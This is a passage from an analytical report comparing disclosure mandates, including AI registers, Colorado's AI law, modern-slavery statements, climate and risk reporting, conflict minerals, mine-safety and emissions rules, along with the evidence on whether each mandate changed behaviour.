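Das and colleagues also criticise the entries' content. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses, and many mention no limitations or possible errors. Departments rarely explain how they train staff to question a system's output. The researchers warn that such a register risks becoming a "performative compliance exercise". The government called this first version a "minimum viable product" and published it to gather feedback, so the warning may be harsh, but a finished register with the same fields would still lack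 this information.

### Inventories that rely on self-reporting

New York City publishes an annual report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. In 2023 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised the city's oversight of AI as incomplete and ad hoc. A follow-up found that the city had only partly implemented his recommendations by April 2026, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete inventory of AI tools because it relied on agencies to report their own. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

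The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies may have become more open or may just have been using more AI, and the total doesn't show how many tools they left out. A law passed in 2025 requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate tools and handle complaints. Shortly before the school year began in September, City & State reported that the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

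American federal agencies must also list their AI uses, under Executive Order 13960. Scassa explains that each department maintains its own inventory, though the government also publishes overview data. Here too, if an agency overlooks a tool or decides that it isn't AI, outsiders have no entry to question. The Dutch national register goes further in some respects. It lists the specific data a system uses and has 13 entries related to policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing.

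A central office could check how complete these lists are by comparing them with software contracts, budgets and IT records. It would find purchased tools more easily than tools agencies built themselves, which make up about 43% of Canada's register.

### What legislators did with incomplete records

Even a poor record can give people outside an agency something specific to ask about. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian legislator cited the visa-triage assessment in a parliamentary committee and asked the immigration minister how it had reduced the risk of bias. The legislator had first praised the minister warmly, and took for granted that the assessment had worked. A tougher questioner could have asked for the bias tests that the department had declined to publish.

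In a written question in September 2023, Matthew Green, the member for Hamilton Centre, asked departments to list every assessment they had conducted, its impact level and any breach of the directive. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) listed the department's seven assessments, all at Level II. It reported no findings of breach by the department or its employees, and a "perfect score" for compliance in a government management review. These details let outsiders ask why seven different systems, including one that gave final approval to some Ukrainian applicants, all received the same rating. There may be a good reason, since several of the tools could only approve or sort applications.

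Answers from separate assessments can also reveal more when combined. The Government of Canada compiled its register partly from published assessments, access-to-information requests and replies to parliamentary questions. Researchers could see from the combined list that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems, which no single department's assessment would have revealed. Incomplete disclosure can therefore help people ask better questions, though these examples are not evidence that any department changed a system as a result.

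### Colorado's assessment duty

Colorado tried to impose a similar duty on private companies. Its 2024 AI Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Companies using such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact, review it annually and publish a summary.

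The duty never took effect. Government Technology reported that legislators postponed it from 1 February to 30 June 2026. xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and Colorado's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

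Duball reports in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* that Colorado's new AI law contains no duty of care, risk-management programme or impact assessment. A comparison in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists the remaining governance requirements as "None". Companies must instead tell people about automated decisions, explain them, correct errors and let people request a human review. They must also keep records for three years (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). These duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" the decision, which leaves companies discretion over which decisions are covered.

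The rights to an explanation and a human review may be more useful to someone refused a loan than an assessment full of stock paragraphs. But these rights apply only after a decision about one person, so they are a poor way to discover that a system is wrongly refusing a whole group. An assessment would have required the company to look for that pattern before it refused anyone.

Enforcement of the replacement law is also uncertain. LawFuel reports that a court stay covers both laws and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to file that request once the state finishes writing the detailed rules.

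## Modern-slavery statements in the United Kingdom and Australia

Most AI disclosure laws are too new to show whether companies' reports improve with practice, but laws on modern slavery have a longer record. A 2015 Act requires large companies in the United Kingdom to publish an annual statement on how they keep slavery out of their businesses and supply chains. Australia passed a stricter version in 2018. Modern slavery covers forced labour, human trafficking and other exploitation that people cannot refuse or leave because of threats, coercion or deception. As with conflict minerals, the worst abuses may happen at distant suppliers, so outsiders can seldom check what a company writes.

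### What each law requires

Section 54 of the UK's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* applies to companies and partnerships that supply goods or services, do some business in the UK and have an annual turnover of £36 million or more. Each must describe the steps it took that year to prevent slavery and trafficking, or state that it took none. The Act lists six subjects that a statement "may" cover: the company's structure and supply chains, its policies, its due diligence (how it checks for abuses), where the risks lie, how effective its measures are, and staff training. A company can therefore comply by saying in one sentence that it did nothing. According to the Act's official notes, companies need take no action beyond preparing the statement.

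The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. If a company publishes nothing, the government can ask a court to order it to comply. A company that defies the order may face an unlimited fine, according to the United Nations crime office's summary, *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*. Official guidance left it to consumers, investors and campaign groups to put pressure on companies that do too little.

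Australia's *Modern Slavery Act 2018* covers organisations with annual revenue above A$100 million. According to the *Modern Slavery Act Factsheet*, they must describe the risks in their operations and supply chains, what they did about them, how they judge whether it worked, and how they consulted the companies they own or control. They must also cover remediation of harm to victims. The board or an equivalent body must approve the statement, as in the UK. The government publishes statements on a free public register, whereas section 54 requires a British company only to publish its statement on its own website. The Australian minister can ask a company to explain a failure to comply, but the Act included no fines when it passed.

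### Companies that publish nothing

In 2018 the British government asked three parliamentarians to review the Modern Slavery Act. Field, Butler-Sloss and Miller (2019), in *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act*, cited an estimate that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying, and found that a number of companies treated the duty as a "tick-box exercise". A campaign group said, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO welcomes Independent Review recommendations to strengthen Modern Slavery Act*, that 43% of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock market, failed to comply in 2017. The government had never asked a court to order a company to comply.

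The 40% figure can only be an estimate, because nobody had a full list of the companies the law covered. Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss (2019), in *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 second interim report*, explained that the Act does not define "carrying on a business" in the UK, so outsiders could not tell which companies owed a statement, which is another case of null compliance. The reviewers pointed to a remedy the government had already used for gender pay gap reports. Officials had listed the employers that seemed to be covered, then written to ask each one whether it was.

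Some companies probably don't publish a statement because they don't know they have to. *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting*, a study published by the University of Nottingham, found that 80% of agricultural businesses that had newly passed the £36 million threshold did not engage with the law. Among businesses that had dropped out of the group and returned, only one failed to publish a statement. If the returning businesses complied because they had learned the rules the first time, a letter to each new entrant might achieve more than a heavier penalty.

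A central register doesn't solve this problem, since it holds only what companies submit. Australia had a register from the start, yet a 2023 statutory review still recommended making clear who must report. A register does let people find and compare statements. Before Britain had an official one, two campaign groups ran rival collections, which confused users. The British government has since opened its own register, but section 54 does not oblige companies to use it.

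### What changes when a subject is mandatory

The most direct comparison of the two laws is in *AIMSCheck* (Bora, Arodi and colleagues, 2025). An expert read 50 randomly chosen statements from the British register and marked every sentence that addressed a given subject. The researchers compared the results with 50 Australian statements that experts had annotated under the same guidelines.

| Subject | British law | Australian law | British statements that mention it | Australian statements that mention it |
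|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to reduce risk | Required, unless the company says it took none | Required | 100% | 100% |
| Supply chains | Suggested | Required | 75% | 96% |
| Where the risks lie | Suggested | Required | 55% | 92% |
| How the company judges effectiveness | Suggested | Required | 69% | 86% |
| Remediation | Not mentioned | Required | 45% | 50% |
| Board approval | Board must approve | Board must approve, and the statement must say so | 51% | 98% |

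Among the subjects that British law suggests but does not require, the gap between the two countries is widest for the description of risks, at 37 percentage points. Nearly half of the British statements described steps against slavery without saying where slavery might occur. With 50 statements from each country, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though chance might explain much of the 17-point gap on effectiveness.

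Mandatory criteria may not be the only reason for the better Australian results. Three experts read the Australian statements together, while only one read the British ones, and three readers miss less than one. The Australian statements were also longer. Australian officials check whether companies meet their obligations, while the British reviewers found no public body doing so.

The exact wording of a duty affects what readers can learn from a statement. Both laws require board approval, but the British Act does not require companies to mention it in the statement, so readers cannot tell whether the board approved a British statement that omits it.

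The Australian requirement seems to have made little difference to how many companies discuss remediation. Some may not discuss it because they have found no victims and so have no harm to put right. Under Canada's more recent law, companies answer a narrower question about income that vulnerable families lose because of a company's measures against forced or child labour, and 82% of 50 Canadian statements addressed remediation. Canadian companies were also franker, as admissions of inaction were about four times as common in their statements as in the British ones, and promises of future action were about a fifth as common. Companies seem to find a narrow question harder to avoid, even when they have to answer that they have done nothing.

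Bora and colleagues also used a language model to compare British industries. Companies in industry and infrastructure described their risks less often than those in commerce and healthcare, although manufacturing and construction are among the sectors with the highest risk of modern slavery. The sample is too small to establish a pattern, but if the difference holds more widely, readers get less information about some of the companies where the risk is highest.

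### Separating action from vague text

A company can address every mandatory subject without telling readers anything useful. *AIMS.au* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset to help software distinguish such statements from informative ones. The dataset contains 5,731 Australian statements from 2019 to 2023, with more than 800,000 sentences. The researchers turned the Act's seven criteria into eleven questions and hired annotators to mark the sentences that answered each one. For the eight harder questions, which covered only the 4,657 statements shorter than 15 pages, two people read each statement independently, and a third corrected the result if they disagreed too much.

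The researchers wrote examples, modelled on real statements, of what should and should not count. Their examples for supply chains run roughly as follows.

| Type of text | What the company writes | Why it does or doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It buys timber from suppliers in Southeast Asia | Names a product and a region |
| Ambiguous | It may buy sensitive goods from higher-risk countries | Would count only if nearby text named the goods or countries |
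| Vague | It sometimes contracts other companies for services | True of almost every company |
| Distracting | It distributes its products to more than 10,000 customers | Precise, but about customers instead of suppliers |

Relevant text was scarce. Actions to reduce risk got the most coverage, but on average only about one sentence in five was relevant even to those. Longer statements often took more than 45 minutes to annotate and did not necessarily contain more information.

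Annotators also agreed least about actions to reduce risk. Of the sentences that either annotator marked, both marked only 53%, compared with 73% across the eight harder questions. A regulator that tried to penalise vague statements would face the same disagreements, and companies could exploit them.

"Relevant" is also a low standard. One model answer gets credit for progress on a modern-slavery policy and an updated whistleblowing policy, neither of which shows that any worker is better off. Annotators counted future plans as relevant, as well as past actions.

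A Canadian company's statement quoted in *AIMSCheck* mixes specific and generic text. The company writes that it "does not currently provide training" on forced or child labour. It also says that employees must "review and confirm compliance with the Code" every year, which is boilerplate, and it promises "targeted training" without giving a date. The admission about current training is the least flattering of the three sentences but the most useful, because any employee could contradict it and a reader can compare it with next year's statement.

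Companies have a legal reason to avoid such admissions. Businesses and their lawyers told Field and colleagues that they worried about disclosing anything that could expose them to lawsuits, and that this worry was unavoidable whichever department was responsible for the statement.

### How well language models did

AIMS.au tested whether language models could find the relevant sentences and graded them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses relevant sentences or flags irrelevant ones. For example, if a document has 100 relevant sentences and a model flags 100 sentences, half of them correctly, the model scores 0.5.

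OpenAI's GPT-4o, given written instructions and a little surrounding text, averaged 0.60. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model from Meta, averaged 0.72 after the researchers trained it on the annotated statements. It scored highest (0.93) at finding board approval, which is a formality, and lowest (0.50) at finding how companies judge whether their measures work. It scored 0.67 for actions to reduce risk.

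In *Judging by the Rules*, Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the software's answers easier to check. They trained a small model to justify each answer against written rules, while a second model graded the justifications. The small model averaged 0.64 on nine of the questions, ahead of GPT-4o, and human readers judged that its explanations followed the rules more closely. The researchers still leave the final decision to a person.

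All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But when experts disagree about whether a sentence is vague, there is no settled answer for a model to match. It is also impossible to determine from the text alone whether a company trained its staff, whichever model is used.

By the researchers' figures, 70 interns in one Australian project spent more than 5,000 hours reviewing 1,500 statements, or a little over three hours each. At that rate, about six full-time staff could read the roughly 3,000 statements that Australian companies publish each year. That is a more manageable task than the researchers suggest when they argue that there are too many statements for people to read. The Australian government analyses all the statements annually, but it publishes only overall statistics, so outsiders can't see how it judged any one company.

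### Did the statements change anything?

Mandatory criteria have not secured even basic compliance in Australia. Bora and colleagues summarise *Broken Promises*, a 2022 study in which experts examined statements from 92 organisations. Most did not meet the basic reporting requirements, and only a third gave evidence of some effective action against the risks. More than half of the promises in earlier statements remained unfulfilled in later ones. These findings are consistent with the higher Australian percentages in *AIMSCheck*, because *AIMSCheck* counted a statement as covering a subject if it had just one sentence on it.

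These studies measured what companies wrote. There seems to be no good evidence that the statements changed what companies bought or reduced the number of people in forced labour. John McMillan's 2023 statutory review of the Australian Act found no hard evidence that the Act had yet made a meaningful difference to people living in modern slavery.

The available totals can't settle the question. The number of potential victims identified in the UK more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, from 3,266 to 6,993. But a growing share were British children exploited by drug gangs and other criminals, which has little to do with corporate supply chains. The count may also have risen because the authorities were looking harder. A better test would compare the purchasing of companies just above the £36 million threshold with that of companies just below it. Even this would reveal little in British agriculture,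 where most businesses that had newly crossed the threshold ignored the law.

Defenders of the reporting laws point to changes inside companies. *Reading Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 socio-legally*, an Oxford research abstract, calls the section "a breakthrough in raising awareness" of exploitation in global supply chains, despite its light enforcement. The British reviewers agreed that awareness had grown, and described companies that had begun training new staff to recognise and report modern slavery. Company lawyers told the reviewers that businesses had started to treat modern slavery as a legal compliance issue, though the lawyers also credited foreign laws such as France's duty of vigilance.

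There is a reasonable case for the reporting duty as a first step. A company that has never mapped its suppliers cannot fix much, and the duty gives someone there a reason to start. Published statements also made it possible to count companies' broken promises. But most of the evidence that companies pay more attention to modern slavery comes from the companies themselves, and board approval doesn't show that directors read the statement closely.

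Some businesses are also dissatisfied with the reporting model. *Australia's Modern Slavery Act*, a report based on a survey and focus groups with businesses in 2022 and 2023, found that all respondents wanted reforms that would help victims instead of encouraging more "cosmetic compliance". Companies that pay for real checks have a commercial reason to want reform, because competitors can satisfy the current law with a few paragraphs.

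British lawmakers expected consumers and civil society to use the statements to hold big businesses to account, as Hsin and Pietropaoli explain in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*. But the 2019 reviewers found that consumers were often unaware of this role. The statements also often didn't describe the risks.

### From reporting to prevention

The 2019 reviewers wanted Parliament to stop allowing companies to report that they had taken no steps, and to require them to cover the six subjects and consider their entire supply chains. They also proposed fines based on turnover and a named board member personally accountable for each statement. In a later government consultation, most respondents supported making the subjects mandatory, though some warned of more box-ticking. As of August 2026, section 54 still left the subjects optional and allowed companies to report that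 they had taken no steps.

The British government then announced a larger change. In *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 4 November, the business secretary called the existing approach to forced labour fragmented and too reliant on voluntary action and reporting. The government plans to make large businesses identify, assess and address the risks of human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. Ingham (2026) reports in *Firms face product bans if forced labour checks are not carried out* that companies that fail to check for forced labour could have their products withdrawn from sale. A separate immigration and asylum bill would strengthen the Modern Slavery Act.

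The new duty would apply only to businesses with a turnover above £350 million, nearly ten times the reporting threshold. Companies between the two thresholds would still have to report but would not have to act on what they found.

Trade pressure helped bring about the British plan. UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026) says the United States had cited Britain's weak safeguards when justifying new tariffs. The parliamentary committee behind the reports had also questioned the fashion retailer Shein, whose representative repeatedly declined to say whether its products contained Chinese cotton. Section 54 does not require a company to disclose that information in its statement.

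Australia announced its own reform in July 2026, also after an American tariff threat, according to BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026). The government plans to make it a crime for companies with revenue above A$100 million to fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains, and to introduce civil penalties for breaking the existing reporting rules. Carolino's *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery* (2026) reported in August that the government was consulting on the details. One option is deferred prosecution, in which a company avoids trial if it meets agreed conditions.

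A company could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps. *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry* (Kelly, 2026) reports the Business Council of Australia's objection that criminal penalties put paperwork ahead of fixing the problem. The council represents the companies that would face prosecution, but its concern has some basis. American judges often accepted an employer's anti-discrimination policy without asking whether it worked, and Australian courts could do the same with a supplier code of conduct. That would be less likely if the law defined reasonable steps by what a company did after it found a risk, such as repaying workers' recruitment fees or changing suppliers.

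## Sustainability, mine-safety and conflict-minerals disclosures

Researchers have no good evidence that modern-slavery statements reduced forced labour, but they have found effects from some other reporting laws. After the United States made mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports, injuries at their mines fell relative to other mines. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their total greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut emissions more than similar companies elsewhere in Europe, at least for a couple of years. In both cases the information was already public. An American law on minerals from Central Africa has had much less apparent effect, despite more than a decade of filings.

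Ordinary sustainability reporting is often vague. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of the economic research, cites an estimate that 83% of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosed some sustainability information, but that about half of registered companies provided fairly generic or boilerplate text. Precise rules do not guarantee disclosure either. The SEC requires companies to disclose certain environmental penalties, but one study in the review found a non-compliance rate of 72%.

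### How software identifies a vague climate promise

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured it in 14,584 annual reports that large companies published from 2010 to 2020. They further trained ClimateBERT, a language model for climate text, on passages that people had labelled.

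The software first finds the passages about climate, then picks out those in which the company commits to something or describes an action, and finally labels each of these as specific or not. A specific passage contains details about the company that someone could check. Three invented examples show the difference.

| Passage | Is it a commitment or action? | Is it specific? |
|---|---|---|
| "Flooding could disrupt our suppliers" | No | Not counted |
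| "We are committed to reducing our impact on the climate" | Yes | No, so it counts as cheap talk |
| "By 2030 we will cut emissions from our own plants by 40% from their 2019 level" | Yes | Yes |

If a company makes 20 commitments and 12 are vague, its cheap-talk score is 60%. Because the score is a percentage, a report does not score better just for being long, whereas it could if the measure counted filled sections.

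An earlier version of the study, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions* (2022), found less cheap talk among companies that investors had engaged directly through targeted climate initiatives, but not among those that used voluntary disclosure frameworks. This may be because investors who ask a company about its plans can reject a vague answer, but they may also have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway.

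*Discourse vs emissions* (2025), another language-model study, reports more favourable results. It found specific disclosures from 77.6% of companies, including 83.1% of those with an explicit climate commitment and 42.9% of those without one. These figures count companies, whereas Bingler and colleagues measured the share of commitments that were vague, so both results can be right. Some companies also describe concrete work without making an explicit climate commitment.

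A company can still break a specific promise, and software that reads only the promise cannot detect this. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) warns that a company that talks a lot about climate while its emissions rise may deserve investigation, but that this mismatch does not measure the gap between a particular promise and its fulfilment. For example, the company with the 2030 target above could emit more this year and still meet its target.

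Auditing seems to help. *Climate disclosure in financial statements* compared EU companies' climate disclosures in their audited accounts with those they made elsewhere. The audited disclosures matched the companies' exposure to climate risk more closely, and they seemed to displace empty statements. A company that lowers the stated value of a power station because of climate policy has to choose a figure, and its auditor can ask how the company calculated it.

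### Do investors learn more from specific risks?

American public companies must also describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. These sections tend to contain boilerplate, partly because lawyers write them with lawsuits in mind. For example, a company and its competitors can all repeat the warning "we depend on a small number of suppliers" year after year.

*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) tested whether more specific warnings are more useful. The researchers used software to count names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, percentages and sums of money, then divided the count by the number of words. The supplier warning above scores zero. "We buy 70% of our sensors from one factory in Osaka" has two specific items in 11 words. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk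 sections, and financial analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks.

The market may have been reacting partly to events. A company that has just lost a factory has both more news and more names to mention, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of the news. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, and a company could raise it by adding irrelevant place names. Still, the result contradicts the idea that readers ignore this kind of text whatever it contains.

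Regulators cannot simply demand more detail everywhere. Christensen, Hail and Leuz point out that the more specific a reporting standard is, the fewer companies it fits. They also cite evidence that companies often respond to new disclosure requirements by adding boilerplate.

### The companies that could not trace their minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, includes a section on tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had been funding themselves by selling or taxing minerals. Congress wanted to reduce that income by using publicity to make companies check their suppliers.

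Under the SEC's rule, a company that needs conflict minerals for its products must make a "reasonable" inquiry into which countries they came from. Depending on the findings, it may also have to carry out due diligence, a fuller investigation of the minerals' source and who handled them. The company must publish the result, but Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that it faces no penalty if it finds that its purchases supported the conflict.

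The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, regularly samples the filings. The table gives its estimates for companies that conducted due diligence.

| Year | Share that could not determine where their minerals came from |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2020 | 44% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 62% |

The estimates can be off by up to about 10 percentage points and GAO's wording varies slightly, so the rise since 2020 may be smaller than it looks. But there is no sign of steady improvement. The share is lower among all filers because not every company does due diligence. About 79% of filers did in 2015, so roughly 53% of all filers investigated and could not confirm a source. The law was meant to reveal whether companies' minerals had financed or benefited armed groups, but GAO (2016) estimated that about 97% of the companies that did due diligence could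 not determine this.

These filings are not necessarily theater, because gold is easy to smuggle and a manufacturer may be many suppliers away from the mine. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* found that many companies used supplier surveys, smelter audits and mineral-tracing schemes, and that some still ran into difficulties. "We could not determine the source" may therefore be an honest answer. But a company that identified 95% of its smelters can give the same answer as one that sent out a single survey and stopped. Requiring companies to report the share of smelters they identified would let readers tell the two apart.

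Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says* describes GAO's finding that the conflict-minerals disclosure rule had not reduced violence in the Congo and had probably had no effect in neighbouring countries. Experts and others whom GAO consulted did credit the rule with raising international awareness. Peace is a harsh test, because a reporting rule for American-listed companies was never likely to end a war with many causes. It would be fairer to judge the rule by whether armed groups earned less from minerals, but most of the filings can't be used to determine that either.

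Enforcement has also been light. In May 2026, companies still had to make a good-faith inquiry and file the results, but relief from enforcement of some due-diligence provisions was still in effect, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

### Mine safety records that were already public

Another reporting duty in the Dodd-Frank Act has had much better results. Since 2010, public companies that own American mines have had to include safety information in their annual and quarterly financial reports, and SEC rules require it for each mine. The items are easy to count, such as citations for serious violations, orders issued because of imminent danger, and the value of proposed fines. A company must also file a separate notice with the SEC soon after it receives an imminent-danger order.

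The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspectorate, already published these records on its website. That makes the disclosure duty unusually useful to researchers, because any effect must come from putting the facts where investors would see them rather than from revealing new information.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. The same inspectors enforced the same safety law at both groups of mines, but only the registered owners had the new reporting duty. The study used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether safety at the two groups diverged once the duty began. If coal prices or new equipment changed safety equally at all mines, the change would cancel out.

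Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at registered owners' mines, relative to other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies made real changes. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection. Measuring per hour matters because a mine could otherwise look safer just because inspectors visited it less often.

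Investors seem to have noticed the new reports. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a preliminary case study of one mining company, found no significant reaction to its regular safety disclosures. One company is weak evidence against a large sample, but investors may well react more to an urgent notice than to a quarterly table.

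Several other things, including tougher enforcement by inspectors, could have contributed to the safety gains. Congress acted after a series of fatal accidents in underground coal mines, and Mondaq's *House Finance Committee Approves Legislation to Repeal Dodd-Frank Act Mine Safety Disclosure* notes that those accidents had also led to the tougher enforcement. Tougher enforcement at every mine would not bias the comparison unless large public companies responded to it more than private owners did. In that case, the study's estimate of the reporting duty's effect would include some of the effect of enforcement.

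The drop in injuries may also reflect underreporting, because operators report injuries themselves and an owner worried about investors has a reason to record fewer. But citations, which inspectors write, fell by a similar proportion.

Some of the danger may also have moved to mines whose owners have no duty to disclose. The review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz reports that SEC-registered owners became more likely than others to shut down dangerous mines. If production then shifted to private owners, national safety would have improved by less than 13%. Woody objects that a law meant to protect miners should not depend on whether their employer is registered with the SEC.

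### Greenhouse-gas reporting in Britain

The British study has a similar design and a better measure of the outcome. From the autumn of 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange had to publish their total greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. This covered direct emissions from their own fuel and plants (Scope 1) and indirect emissions from the electricity and heat they bought (Scope 2). They also had to give a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. The board approved the report, the company's auditor reviewed it, and directors could be fined for recklessness.

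Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, took emissions data from a public register rather than from company reports. Large industrial sites in the EU's carbon market already had to measure their direct emissions by a standard method and have accredited outsiders verify them. The register listed each site's figures both before and after the British rule. The researchers traced each site to its owner and added up each owner's emissions. Before the rule, a member of the public who wanted those totals would have had to do the same.

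They compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. In simplified form, their equation was:

ln(emissions) = *a* + *b* × Post + *c* × (Post × British) + other factors

"Post" is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before, and "British" is 1 for companies subject to it. The number *c* measures how much more the British companies' emissions changed than the others'. Suppose British emissions fell from 100 to 85 while the others' fell from 100 to 92. British emissions would then be about 8% lower than if they had followed the others' trend (85/92 is about 92%). The study found a similar effect, with *c* at about −0.08 in the site-level data and similar estimates at the company level.

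Emissions fell by about 13% relative to production costs and 10% relative to sales, so the companies had not simply produced less. Their profit margins did not fall significantly. More than two-thirds of the British companies had already been giving emissions data to a voluntary project, but without binding standards or outside checks. Downar and colleagues suggest that the mandate may have completed the unravelling that voluntary disclosure had left unfinished.

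The main evidence that the rule caused the 8% difference is that emissions in the two groups moved in parallel for the three years before the change and separated as soon as the rule began. The researchers also left out power producers, because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on them in 2013, and sites that closed, because the closures probably had nothing to do with disclosure.

The finding is still less secure than it looks from the single figure. All 24 affected companies were British, so any other British event in 2013 that affected listed manufacturers would look the same in the data. The same regulations also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed. A company could also reduce its Scope 1 emissions by switching off its own generator and buying electricity, which moves the emissions to Scope 2, or by shifting production outside Europe, which the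 register did not cover. The gap closed again after about two years.

Other estimates vary considerably. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same British rule using voluntary reports and private estimates. Tomar studied a 2010 American rule that required thousands of manufacturing sites to report their emissions.

| Study | Emissions data | Estimated cut |
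|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues, 2020 draft | Carbon-market register | 14–18% |
| Downar and colleagues, published version | Carbon-market register | About 8% |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | Voluntary reports and private estimates | About 16% |
| Tomar | Reported by sites, with earlier years estimated | 7.9% |

The same team's estimate roughly halved between the draft and the published version, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Tomar also found a cut, using a different method in another country, which supports the direction. Tomar's evidence also suggests that disclosure can work without pressure from investors or customers, by letting site managers see how they compare with their peers.

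Evidence from China fits the same pattern. Cities with more companies subject to a 2008 reporting rule had larger falls in industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide, and the companies became less profitable. Christensen, Hail and Leuz caution that most such studies examine narrow rules that require companies to report specific items, so they may not predict the effects of a broad sustainability mandate.

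### What the EU built and then removed

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, a broad mandate of that kind, was an attempt to give sustainability reports some of the features of financial accounts. Companies would follow common European standards, so that competitors reported the same quantities in the same way. They would report both how environmental and social problems affect them and how they affect the environment and society. Standards for individual industries, such as mining or farming, would add the details that matter in each. Digital tags would let software pull the same item from thousands of reports, and an outside firm would check the contents.

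The largest companies published their first reports in 2025, when the EU was already scaling back its reporting rules in the name of simplification. A "stop-the-clock" directive postponed some of the requirements that year, as A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026) explains. A second directive, in force since 18 March 2026, reduced the requirements.

The largest cut was to the number of companies covered. The earlier rules applied to listed companies and to any company that met two of three thresholds: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees (Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026)). The rules now cover only companies that exceed both €450 million in turnover and 1,000 employees, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). A manufacturer with 600 staff and €200 million in turnover used to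 have to report in full and no longer has to report at all, though it can use a voluntary standard.

Other changes affect what readers can learn from the companies that remain. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* (2026) reports that the EU removed the industry standards and limited what companies can ask of suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees. Small businesses had complained, fairly, of too many questionnaires, and the limit spares them. But it also restricts information about suppliers, where the worst problems may be, as with minerals and forced labour. *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (Exten-Wright, 2026) reports that companies also gained wider rights to withhold information.

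The EU kept a weaker form of outside checking. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) says that "limited assurance" remains mandatory, with a standard due by July 2027. In limited assurance, the checker does enough work to say whether anything suggests the report is wrong. The EU dropped its plan to require reasonable assurance later, which is the fuller examination that auditors give to financial accounts. It also postponed digital tagging until it has adopted detailed rules.

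The EU therefore kept common standards and some verification, at least for very large companies, but gave up much of the comparability between companies' reports. An industry standard would have specified exactly which waste a chemical company should count. Without one, each company has more discretion over which topics are important enough to report.

### The units that AI safety reports lack

Downar and colleagues explain that emissions are an exception among sustainability topics because they involve physical measurements, agreed boundaries between one company's emissions and another's, and a formula for adding different gases together. Most other topics have no accepted way to measure improvement, which makes it nearly impossible for an outsider to verify. AI safety currently has the same problem.

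| | Mine safety | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
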